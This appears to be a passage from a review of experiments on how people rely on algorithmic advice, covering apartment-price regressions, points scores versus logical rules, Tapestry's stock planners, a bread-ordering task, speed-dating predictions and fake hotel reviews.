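*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,800 participants in total. The researchers preregistered them, filing their hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected people to follow a short, visible model more closely when it was right. For the first experiment, they also predicted that how the model was shown would affect how well people caught its mistakes. They didn't commit to a direction, but they suspected that a visible model would make mistakes easier to catch.

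### Pricing an apartment

The task was to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the model's prediction is $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000, or $1,015,000. The apartment sold for $925,000, so the prediction was about 10% too high.

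The formula greatly overprices an apartment that has too many bathrooms for its size. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model prices at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. Few buyers would pay another $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, but the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the apartment's size.

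The other version of the model used eight inputs. It kept the three numbers above and added coefficients for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. It predicted a price of $1,475,960 for the three-bathroom apartment. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, so both versions showed $1.5 million for it. The researchers also chose the ordinary apartments so that the rounded predictions matched.

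The first experiment randomly assigned to five groups 1,250 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks. One group had no model. Each of the other four had either the two-input or the eight-input version, with the coefficients either visible or hidden. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment, even those the two-input model ignored.

Participants practised on ten apartments, where they saw the model's prediction, estimated the price and then learned the real price. They then priced twelve new apartments without learning the real prices. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The unusual apartments always came last, because people tend to lose trust in a model after seeing it make a mistake.

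The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and with prices and fees a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people. The third used a two-stage design with 999 people. They priced all twelve apartments before learning that there was a model, then priced them again while seeing the model's prediction and their own first answer. The researchers collected all the first answers in advance because, in a pilot that introduced the model after the first apartment, people who could see the two-input formula apparently learned its coefficients and used them in their later "unaided" answers.

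The table gives the averages for the ten ordinary apartments.

| | 2 inputs, visible | 8 inputs, visible | 2 inputs, hidden | 8 inputs, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction (first experiment) | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| The same (second, lower prices) | $12,000 | $26,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| Distance between own price and the model's (first) | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
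| The same (second, lower prices) | $14,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| The same (third) | $123,000 | $125,000 | $142,000 | $131,000 |
| Weight of advice (third) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The first two rows measure simulatability. People were clearly best at predicting the two-input model's output when they could see its coefficients, which fits Slack and colleagues' finding that people handle smaller calculations better. But they were worst at predicting the eight-input model's output when they could see its coefficients. Even a regression with eight inputs, though tiny by machine learning standards, was too much for these participants to work through in the moment.

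Being able to predict the model's output did not make people follow it more closely. The planned comparison of the visible two-input model with the hidden eight-input one showed no significant difference in any of the three experiments (p = 0.50, 0.63 and 0.38 for distance from the model, and p = 0.21 for weight of advice).

That comparison, however, changes both the model's visibility and the number of inputs. Tables in an earlier version of the paper separate the two effects. In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients ended up about $12,000 further from the model's predictions than people who could not (p = 0.016). In the third, they ended up about $12,000 closer (p = 0.041) and gave the advice more weight (p = 0.001). These were not the planned tests, and $12,000 is about 1% of the average price. Still, visibility seems to have had small effects whose direction depended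 on the experiment's design.

One possible reason for the change is that people in the first experiment had watched the model price ten apartments and seen how close its predictions were. People in the third had no such record, so the coefficients may have been their best reason to believe the predictions. The experiments did not test this explanation.

In the first experiment, people missed the real price of ordinary apartments by $331,000 on average without a model and by $232,000 to $248,000 with one, depending on the display. The errors listed for the two-input model average about $178,000, so people in all four groups would have done better, on average, to copy its answer. Seeing the coefficients did not make them follow the model more closely.

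The third experiment also had a fifth group, who saw the hidden eight-input model's predictions under the label "Human Expert". Their weight of advice was 0.61, compared with 0.60 for the same predictions labelled as a model's. Logg had earlier found that people follow an algorithm more than a person when they know nothing about the quality of either.

### Missing the extra bathrooms

In the first experiment, participants who could see the model's coefficients unexpectedly stayed closer to its inflated price of $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment than those who could not (p = 0.003). The two groups with visible coefficients gave average prices of $1.38 million and $1.48 million, compared with $1.25 million and $1.36 million for the two groups with hidden coefficients. The researchers predicted the same pattern for the second experiment and found it, with averages of $136,000 and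 $146,000 when the coefficients were visible and $122,000 and $132,000 when they were hidden (p < 0.001).

The researchers had invented this apartment, so there was no real price to compare the answers with. They also used a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and 750 square feet, which had sold for $649,000. The two-input model priced it at $1,190,000. People with visible coefficients missed the real price by more than people with hidden ones in both experiments, and everyone who had a model did worse than people without one. (The groups did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's price for this apartment. Both results can hold because that measure treats a price above the model's the same as one below it.)

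The disadvantage did not appear in the third experiment, where people corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment about equally whether or not they could see the model's coefficients (p = 0.85).

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two explanations, which could both be true. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess of the model's prediction while giving their own price. Those who could see the two-input formula accurately guessed that the model's prediction would be far too high. The others often guessed lower because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first price instead.

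The other explanation is information overload. A display full of coefficients draws attention away from the apartment, so people don't notice that a one-bedroom home has three bathrooms. The researchers distinguish this overload of visual attention from the strain of holding too much in memory. In the third experiment, people studied each apartment before the model appeared, so they had a better chance of noticing such oddities.

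A fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested this explanation. It used only the two-input model and removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so they could no longer anchor on that guess. When an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, half the participants saw a red warning and a request to take this into account. The apartments included the earlier three-bathroom one and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million.

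| Average price given by participants | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices, by about $110,000 for each apartment (p < 0.001 for both). Anchoring on a guess of the model's prediction therefore can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, the two groups gave the same average price for the larger apartment, and the remaining gap for the smaller one could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

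This is what one would expect if the coefficients had distracted people, but it doesn't prove that they had. The warning pointed out the bathrooms and also asked people to take them into account, which comes close to asking for a different answer. Another plausible explanation is that the coefficients made the high price seem justified. Someone who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 has a reason to accept $1.5 million for a home with three of them, even if she has noticed how odd the home is. A warning would weaken that justification as well as redirect her attention. Tracking people's eyes or asking them to think aloud could help separate the two explanations, but the researchers collected no such data.

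The results for the number of inputs also fit poorly with the overload account. If too many coefficients distract people from the apartment, eight should distract them more than two, yet the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of inputs on how well people corrected the model's mistakes. Anchoring may have masked an effect in the first two experiments, because the shorter formula also made it easier to guess the model's inflated price. The fourth experiment could have settled this, but it had no eight-input version.

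Some of the evidence fits the overload account better. Across the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's estimates, departed furthest from them on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates of their own. The losses in accuracy were small, at most about $16,000 in the first experiment, and the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

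The results may not hold in other settings. The effect appeared in three samples, which is more replication than most findings in this field have, but one team collected all of them. All the unusual apartments tested the same flaw in the model, the price it put on a bathroom. The participants were lay people who spent one short session on the task and received a flat fee of $2.50 or less, so they had little to lose by missing an extra bathroom. People whose work depends on a model may behave differently, and a field experiment with a fashion company's stock planners offers some evidence on that.

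The experiments also give only indirect evidence about model type. People who couldn't see the coefficients had no reason to think they were using a regression, and the researchers intended the hidden display to stand in for any opaque model, including a neural network. But a real network would make different mistakes, and some might be harder to notice than a regression's error on an apartment with unusually many bathrooms.

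### One rule as conditions or as points

Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, kept a model fully visible and changed only how they wrote it down, using a list of logical conditions in one version and a points score in the other.

An invented rule for loan applications shows how two such versions can be equivalent. Suppose a lender wants to flag anyone with at least two of three problems: a missed payment, less than a year in the current job, and debts larger than a year's income. Written as conditions, the rule flags an applicant who has

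- a missed payment and a new job, or
- a missed payment and large debts, or
- a new job and large debts.

This format is called disjunctive normal form. Each line lists conditions, and the rule flags any applicant who meets all the conditions on at least one line. The same rule can be written as a points score that gives one point for each problem and flags anyone with two or more. Both versions give the same result for every possible applicant.

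Points scores, which doctors can add up in their heads, are popular in medicine, where decisions must often be quick and based on incomplete information. *Supplementary Material for AgentScore* (2026), which presents a method for generating such scores, describes them as short sets of explicit rules that use a few routinely available inputs and as central to evidence-based care.

In the experiment, people relied more on the points score than on the logical conditions, and they lost more from their mistakes with it. The researchers then made the score look more complicated by using coefficients that were not whole numbers. In the loan example, the three problems might count for 1.3, 1.1 and 1.2 points, with a threshold of 2.2. Any two problems would still reach the threshold, but one alone would not, so the rule would flag the same people. With this more complicated-looking score, participants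 behaved much as they did with the logical conditions.

The comparison is unusually clean because even the model's structure stays the same. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences, so it is hard to say how much weight the result deserves. Still, it suggests that "transparent" is too broad a label to predict behaviour. If the result holds up, a format that doctors value for its simplicity may lead them to check less.

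It is unclear why people relied more on the simple score. A whole-number score may look like settled official advice, or people may follow whichever version is easiest to apply. The more complicated coefficients would weaken both effects, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

### How much reliance would be reasonable?

Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun's other study, *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (2024), compared decisions made with a transparent model and with a black box to find out whether people relied on the model more than was reasonable given the information they had. Many studies, including *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, count the wrong recommendations that people followed. That count can't show whether people relied on the model too much, because someone may have good reasons to follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

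A stricter test needs a rational benchmark, the best result anyone could achieve with the same information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separates this from the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. A person can therefore fall short of the benchmark by following the model too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases.

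*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the imaginary decision-maker behind the benchmark. She sees the person's own judgment, the model's prediction and everything else on the screen, including any explanation. She also knows how often each combination of these occurs with each true answer, and uses this to pick the option with the highest expected payoff in each case. A simpler baseline always follows either the person or the model, whichever is more accurate overall.

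In the earlier example of a person and a model judging 100 cases, both were right in 58 cases, only the model in 22 and only the person in 12. The person followed the model in 14 of the 34 disagreements and finished with 78 correct answers, but would have had 80 by always following the model.

Suppose that 20 of the disagreements concern ordinary cases and 14 concern unusual ones, and that anyone looking carefully could tell which is which. In the ordinary cases, the model is right 18 times and the person twice. In the unusual ones, the person is right 10 times and the model 4 times. The rational decision-maker follows the model in the ordinary disagreements and the person in the unusual ones, which gives 58 + 18 + 10 = 86 correct answers, eight more than the real person got.

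To divide up the eight lost correct answers, imagine a rational decision-maker who may follow the model only 14 times, as often as the real person did. She would follow it in 14 ordinary disagreements and expect to be right in 12.6 of them. Using the person's own answers everywhere else would add an expected 0.6 from the other six ordinary disagreements and 10 from the unusual ones. Her total is 58 + 12.6 + 0.6 + 10 = 81.2. So the real person lost 4.8 correct answers by following the model too rarely and 3.2 by following it at the wrong times.

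The two kinds of loss need different remedies. Telling this person how accurate the model is might persuade her to follow it more often, but it wouldn't help her recognise an unusual case. A warning like the one in the fourth apartment experiment might help her do that.

The benchmark also shows that following wrong advice is not always a fault. The rational decision-maker in the example follows the model in two ordinary cases where it is wrong and the person is right, because nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the other 18. A simple tally would count both as over-reliance. Under the benchmark, over-reliance would mean following the model in more than 20 of the 34 disagreements.

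Real people can't be expected to reach this standard, since they don't know how often each combination of signals leads to each answer. It is an upper limit, so falling short of it doesn't prove carelessness. Researchers can calculate it only if they know those frequencies, which is easiest when they design the task themselves. Nobody could calculate it for the three-bathroom apartment, which never had a price. Participants probably should have priced the apartment lower than they did, but the experiment can't show how much lower would have been reasonable.

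Prior beliefs also make it harder to interpret people's reliance on a transparent model. If a visible rule puts heavy weight on missed payments, a participant who already thinks missed payments matter may follow it because it confirms her view. Another may learn something from the rule and change her mind for good reasons. Both would follow the visible model more than a hidden one, without necessarily over-relying on it. An experimenter who doesn't know what participants believed beforehand can't distinguish these cases from blind acceptance.

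Skirzynski and colleagues therefore controlled for people's prior beliefs and compared their decisions with rational behaviour. They found that transparent models can lead to over-reliance, and that the amount varies between models the researchers would consider equally interpretable. They conclude that transparency alone does not produce appropriate reliance and is "currently counterproductive". Like their experiment on conditions and points, this one appeared as a short conference contribution. A search found no later full paper on either, so outsiders cannot yet examine in detail the results behind this conclusion.

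### Is the display to blame?

Defenders of transparent models can fairly reply that a bad display of a transparent model is evidence only against the display. In the apartment experiments, a line of red text removed the disadvantage without hiding any coefficients, and asking people for their own price first seems to have done the same. If a list of conditions encourages people to follow bad advice less than a points score does, a designer can use the list. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* adds evidence that displays can help, since it reports settings in which explanations reduced overreliance.

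The researchers who ran the apartment experiments largely agree. They list several reasons for wanting clear models with few inputs, such as checking that a model used in court doesn't take account of race. They also relied on transparency themselves to invent an apartment that the model would badly misprice, because they could see from the coefficients that it put an absurd value on extra bathrooms. An engineer who has time to study a visible formula can find a flaw that a user pricing twelve apartments will miss.

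Rudin's argument also holds up despite these experiments because it concerns opaque models that come with explanations, which the apartment experiments didn't test. They compared visible coefficients with no explanation at all. An explained black box also puts extra material on the screen, which may distract or reassure people at least as much as visible coefficients do. The loss of accuracy was also small. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-input model missed the real price by $233,000 on average, compared with $232,000 for those with the hidden one.

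The reply is less convincing if transparency is meant to help the person making the decision. The red warning also helped people who couldn't see the coefficients, and their final prices were at least as far below the model's as those of people who could. Across the four experiments, visible coefficients never made people significantly better at correcting the model's price for an unusual apartment. A good display can apparently stop visible coefficients from doing harm, but that doesn't show that they help.

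Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the coefficients until the user asks for them, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. They didn't test either idea. The warnings in their experiment were always correct, but a real detector would make mistakes. If it missed an unusual case, users might take the lack of a warning as reassurance, and false reassurance made Behzad and colleagues' participants follow more bad advice.

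## A fashion company's stock planners and two algorithms

Stock planners have more at stake than the online workers who priced apartments, because a store that runs out of a popular handbag loses sales. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which planners at a large fashion company received advice from two models, an interpretable one and an opaque one. When the planners felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model than from the interpretable one, and got better results with it.

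### Three weeks of sales or sixteen

The company was Tapestry, a New York group that then included Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. Its planners decide which products to send to each store, and how many. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT's business school, describes the two models. For half of the decisions, the advice came from a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales:

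$$\text{recommendation} = w_1 \times \text{last week} + w_2 \times \text{two weeks ago} + w_3 \times \text{three weeks ago}$$

If the weights were, for example, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a store that sold 20 bags last week and 10 in each of the two weeks before would get a recommendation of 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 bags. A planner can do this sum in her head and see what it leaves out, such as the reason sales rose. Ten bags may be enough if last week's sales came from a promotion that has now ended, but even 15 may be too few if the bag is becoming fashionable.

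For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data plus information such as promotions and holidays. It relied on patterns in past sales instead of a rule written by a person. Such a model could learn how far sales usually drop after a promotion, but a planner could not trace how it reached a particular number. Neither the paper's abstract nor Brown's account names the learning algorithm, so the result can't be attributed to random forests, neural networks or any other type of model. Both give only the direction of the effects, not acceptance rates or sales figures.

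Both models gave recommendations that conflicted with the planners' first judgements. The planners overruled the moving average more often. Brown reports that when the two models performed about equally well, this led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

Acceptance here means following a recommendation, whether or not it was a good one. Stock allocation has no simple right answer, so researchers can't count the good recommendations that planners rejected, and the evidence of under-reliance is the weaker sales. Sales are also a little one-sided as a measure, because sending more stock tends to prevent stockouts and raise sales but can leave a store with bags it has to sell at a discount. Figures for unsold stock would show whether the planners' changes saved money that is not reflected in sales.

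### Why planners overruled the model they understood

To explain the result, DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten planners, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. They concluded that two factors were responsible.

They call the first overconfident troubleshooting. A planner can follow how the model works, but she rejects its recommendation because she believes she understands complex processes better than she does. When the moving average produced a surprising number, planners looked for the reason and often made up a story connecting the inputs to the output. In the example above, a planner who expected to send 10 bags sees 15, remembers the promotion and cuts the order. Her story is sensible, but it may be wrong. She probably understands the formula, which is only a sum of three products, so she is more likely to be wrong about why customers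 bought the bags.

Planners could not question the opaque model's reasoning in this way, but they knew that respected colleagues with the same experience as them had helped to develop and test it. The researchers think the planners accepted its advice because of these two things together. They call the colleagues' influence social proofing, after social proof, the tendency of people in an unclear situation to copy others who they assume know more.

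Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The researchers developed them after seeing the surprising result, from conversations with ten planners at one company.

### What else differed between the two models

Transparency was only one of several differences between the models.

| | Moving average | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Could planners follow the calculation? | Yes | No |
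| Sales history | 3 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Promotions and holidays | Ignored | Included |
| Role of colleagues | None mentioned | Helped develop and test it |

Any of the differences in the last three rows could make planners prefer the opaque model, even if they could see exactly how both models worked. For example, a planner has good reason to correct a model after a promotion if she knows it doesn't account for promotions, and less reason if it does.

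Even if two models perform similarly overall, planners can have better reason to overrule one than the other. Suppose each model misses actual demand by five bags on average, but the moving average's worst errors come just after promotions, when a planner can see them coming, while the other model's errors follow no pattern she could notice. A sensible planner would overrule the moving average more often. The drop in sales suggests that many of the real planners' changes were bad, but some may have come from overdoing a reasonable correction rather than from wrongly believing that they understood the model.

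The experiment is good evidence that professionals will sometimes overrule a simple, visible model at a cost to their employer, but weak evidence that they did so because the model was visible. A stronger design would use the machine-learning model throughout, show its reasoning to some planners and not others, and tell only half of each group that colleagues had helped build it.

Two field experiments by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues also support the narrower conclusion. They took place at a firm whose managers could override a pricing algorithm. The overrides varied greatly in quality and could reduce profits, especially when the researchers had predicted that they would be poor. The experiments did not test transparency.

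Nobody appears to have repeated the Tapestry experiment. Kellogg's list of publications at MIT Sloan has entries as recent as July 2026 but still shows the paper as an October 2022 working paper, with no journal version.

The Tapestry result also looks like the opposite of the result in the apartment experiments, where people who could see a formula stayed too close to its bad advice. The two results are compatible if seeing a calculation helps people find reasons either to accept or to reject the advice. Lay people may find a reason to accept a high price, while planners with years of experience may find reasons to disagree. No experiment has tested this explanation.

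### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers had studied the rejection of good algorithmic advice long before this. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' health predictions with those of statistical algorithms. The algorithms did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in the other 64. Even so, few clinicians used algorithms for such predictions.

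The usual name for this reluctance is algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who popularised the term, reported in 2015 that people abandoned algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported a preference in the other direction in 2019, when lay people favoured advice from an algorithm over advice from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation. (The dominance view uses the same phrase in a narrower sense.)

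The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Dietvorst's participants, unlike Logg's, had seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may start out with a favourable view of algorithms but forgive their mistakes less readily than a person's.

MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* presents Tapestry as an example and says that its planners showed less aversion to the opaque model. Seeing mistakes can't fully explain this difference, because the two models performed equally well. The moving average's mistakes could have been easier to spot, since a planner can predict when a three-week average will be wrong, or any of the differences in the table could have mattered.

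### One ordering algorithm with different explanations

In a 2024 conference paper, *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues avoided this confusion by using one algorithm throughout and changing only what people learned about it. They asked online participants, all college graduates, to run a bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order before knowing how many customers would come. The analysis covers 609 people.

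Economists call this the newsvendor problem. Unsold loaves are wasted, and a shop that orders too few misses sales. The most profitable order $q$ is the one for which

$$P(\text{demand} \le q) = \frac{\text{price} - \text{cost}}{\text{price}}$$

Suppose a loaf costs $1 and sells for $4. The right side is then 0.75, so the shop should order enough to meet demand on 75% of days. For half of the participants, demand was equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 950 loaves, so at these prices the best order would be 50 + 0.75 × 900, or 725. With that order, the shop would throw bread away on about three days out of four. Even perfect advice would look too high most of the time, which makes good advice hard to recognise in this task.

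For the other participants, demand varied only between 450 and 550 loaves. Participants did not know the range in advance, and the algorithm was not given it. The algorithm adjusted its recommendations using earlier sales, and by the last five rounds they were within about 3% of the best order.

Participants placed orders alone for five rounds, then with an algorithm's advice for 30. In each advised round, they first chose their own number, then either kept it or took the algorithm's (a two-stage design). The table shows the share of advised rounds in which they took the algorithm's number.

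| Information about the algorithm | Steady demand | Variable demand | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description only (black box) | 40.1% | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| Why it recommends what it does | 41.7% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| How it calculates, step by step | 29.9% | 46.1% | 37.9% |
| Both explanations | 33.5% | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| Its running profit beside the participant's | 41.2% | 54.8% | 48.2% |

(The paper prints 39.9% as the combined figure for the step-by-step group. The two figures to its left average 37.9%, which also fits the paper's significance tests, so 39.9% is almost certainly a misprint.)

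People who saw the steps of the calculation, laid out as a decision tree, used the advice less. The drop is fairly clear for those who were also told the algorithm's purpose (p = 0.015 against the black box). It is less certain for those who saw only the steps (p = 0.074), although the paper calls it significant. Explaining the algorithm's purpose made no noticeable difference (p = 0.76).

Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the steps made people think they could work out a more profitable order themselves. They call this computational overconfidence, and it closely resembles overconfident troubleshooting. Because the algorithm was the same for everyone, the result supports DeStefano and colleagues' first explanation better than DeStefano's own experiment could. But Altintas and colleagues inferred the overconfidence from people's behaviour, and participants may instead have found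 the steps tedious or unconvincing.

Most participants who rejected the advice would have earned more by following it. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm. Always following the advice would have raised earnings by about 27% on average when demand was variable, but by only 3% when it was steady. Steady demand always fell between 450 and 550, so almost any reasonable guess worked well. The lowest rate of use in the table, 29.9%, comes from this steady-demand group, which had little to gain from the algorithm.

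People also relied on the algorithm more when demand was variable, even though their trust in AI fell. Across the groups with advice, they used the algorithm in 48.3% of rounds when demand was variable and 37.5% when it was steady. Over the experiment, their trust in AI on a seven-point scale fell from 4.47 to 3.82 when demand was variable and rose from 4.41 to 4.82 when it was steady. People seem to have relied on the algorithm when they knew their own guesses were poor, and then disliked the results. However, Dietvorst and Bharti reported in 2020 that people resist algorithmic advice more when the outcome is less certain, so the effect of uncertainty on reliance remains unsettled.

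### Explanations compared with outcomes

A planner or shopkeeper eventually finds out what customers bought. Ahn and colleagues compared the effects of this kind of outcome feedback and of explanations in two experiments, with 800 and 711 online participants. Participants estimated how likely two people who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They saw the couple's ages and races, how well their interests matched, and their ratings of each other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity.

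Participants first judged twelve couples without the AI, two of them for practice. They then went through the same couples again, saw the AI's prediction for each and could revise their own. Some participants got no explanation, some saw a SHAP bar chart of the inputs that mattered most to the model overall, and some saw a LIME chart of the inputs that mattered for that couple. In half of the conditions, participants also learned the actual outcome after each final answer.

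The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice but kept its sign, so moving away from the AI's estimate gives a negative number and moving past it gives a number above 1. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust?* describes someone who first estimates 25%, sees the AI's estimate of 50% and changes hers to 75%. Her weight of advice is 50 ÷ 25, or 2, although her estimate is as far from the AI's as it was at the start. A higher average weight can therefore include some overreaction.

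The table shows how much each kind of information raised the weight of advice, in standard deviations, with the 95% interval in brackets. The estimates are the midpoints of the paper's intervals.

| Added information | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| General explanation | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
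| Explanation for this couple | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

Outcome feedback clearly increased reliance in both experiments. Ahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that explanations brought no robust improvement, but explanations may still have had an effect. All four estimates are positive, and both kinds of explanation raised the weight of advice when the researchers pooled the two experiments. These effects were at most about half the size of the feedback effect. They also depended on which cases the researchers excluded. The plan was to leave out cases where a person's first estimate was within five percentage points of the AI's, but the researchers widened this margin to 15 points.

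People who received feedback relied on the AI more, even though they could see its mistakes, which seems to contradict Dietvorst's result. But they could also see their own mistakes, and the AI was on average more accurate than people in this task. A prediction of 60% also doesn't look badly wrong when the couple doesn't meet again. These results are averages, and the Wharton article reports that some participants distrusted the AI after a single failure.

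Altintas and colleagues found that showing people the algorithm's running profit next to their own did not significantly increase its use compared with the black box (p = 0.44). They recruited the group that saw this feedback four months after the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Feedback may help most when people would otherwise have no idea how good the advice is.

More reliance did not bring much more accuracy in the speed-dating task, where feedback and explanations both had only modest effects on performance.

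### When professionals misjudge their own reliance

In *The Devil You Don’t Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals reported relying more on recommendations that came with more explanation, but their decisions showed no increase in reliance. Altintas and colleagues cite a 2013 forecasting study by Goodwin and colleagues with a similar result. People in that study could say they trusted an explained model more without moving their forecasts closer to its advice.

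The explanations did not increase these professionals' use of the AI, but an employer who surveyed them would conclude that the explanations did. This problem is more direct than the gap between trust and reliance, because the survey question was about reliance itself.

Yet the professionals were more accurate with the fuller explanations. They may have become better at choosing which advice to follow, as designers of explanations hope, without following more of it overall. But they may also have paid closer attention to the task and improved their own judgement, without getting better at judging the advice. Separate rates of following right and wrong advice would help to distinguish these possibilities.

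In a second experiment, Hood let professionals choose how much explanation they received. Having a choice made them more accurate, whichever level they picked, and made them dislike the AI less. They also engaged more with the task when they could adjust the level of detail, which suggests that some of the gain came from effort. Hood concludes that letting people choose may matter more for accuracy than explaining more. Self-described experts still engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms, so offering this choice would probably not have won over every planner at Tapestry.

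## Support vector machines on hotel reviews and leaf images

People who try to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones have very little experience to set against a model's advice, unlike the planners at Tapestry, who had years of it. They do about as well as chance, while a linear support vector machine gets nearly nine in ten right. Because of this gap, researchers often use the task to study what people do with advice that is usually better than their own judgement.

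Most of these experiments use a collection of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, built by Myle Ott and colleagues. Half the reviews come from TripAdvisor, and Mechanical Turk workers invented the other half. According to *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), which uses the same reviews, the workers had seen only each hotel's name and website. The researchers therefore know which reviews are fake, which is hard to establish for reviews found online.

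### Adding up the words

The support vector machine in these experiments is linear, with one weight for each word, and ignores grammar and word order. Suppose that positive weights point towards a fake review, and that the model has these weights for the sentence "My husband loved Chicago but the bathroom was small":

| my | husband | loved | Chicago | but | the | bathroom | was | small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
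| +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.6 |

The weights add up to +0.7, which is above zero, so the model predicts that the review is fake.

The sentence and the numbers are invented, but the heavier weights follow real patterns that Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) taught to some of their participants in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*. Fake reviews tend to focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, while genuine ones describe the physical space more. "Chicago" suggests a review is fake because people who imagine a trip tend to name the city instead of particular places in it.

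To explain a prediction, the software highlights the words with the largest weights, whether positive or negative. The experiments highlighted ten words per review. If only four were highlighted in the example, they would be "Chicago", "bathroom", "husband" and "small". If all four are blue, the reader learns which words mattered but not whether each one suggested a fake or a genuine review. If words that suggest a fake are red and the others green, she sees two of each, with the darkest shade on "Chicago", and can guess the prediction without being told. Lai and her colleagues used both kinds of display, and the difference affects what their results mean.

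If the writer had replaced "Chicago" with "it", and "it" had a weight of zero, the total would fall to −0.2 and the model would classify the review as genuine. Someone who understood why "Chicago" has a large weight could catch some of the mistakes that weight causes. Lai and colleagues give the example of a New York hotel review that mentions Chicago as a comparison, where the word is a specific detail rather than a warning sign.

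### From highlighted words to a stated accuracy

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, measured how much different kinds of help improve people's judgements of hotel reviews. They trained a linear support vector machine on 80% of the reviews, and it classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. They used a one-stage design and assigned 80 Mechanical Turk workers to each kind of help. Each worker did three practice reviews and then judged 20 of the 320, with a small bonus for each correct answer.

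Three groups saw an explanation but no prediction. One group saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted in a single colour, another saw the same words shaded by weight, and the third saw the two most similar training reviews, one genuine and one fake. Lai and Tan did not show whether each word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", because that would have given away the prediction. Both kinds of highlighting improved accuracy slightly but significantly over no help, and the similar reviews did not.

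Lai and Tan doubt that even this improvement came from the highlights themselves. One practice review was a fake with "my" highlighted many times, and one participant described looking for the review with the most "My's" and "I's". Without that practice review, the improvement might have disappeared.

The prediction itself helped much more.

| Help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
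| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

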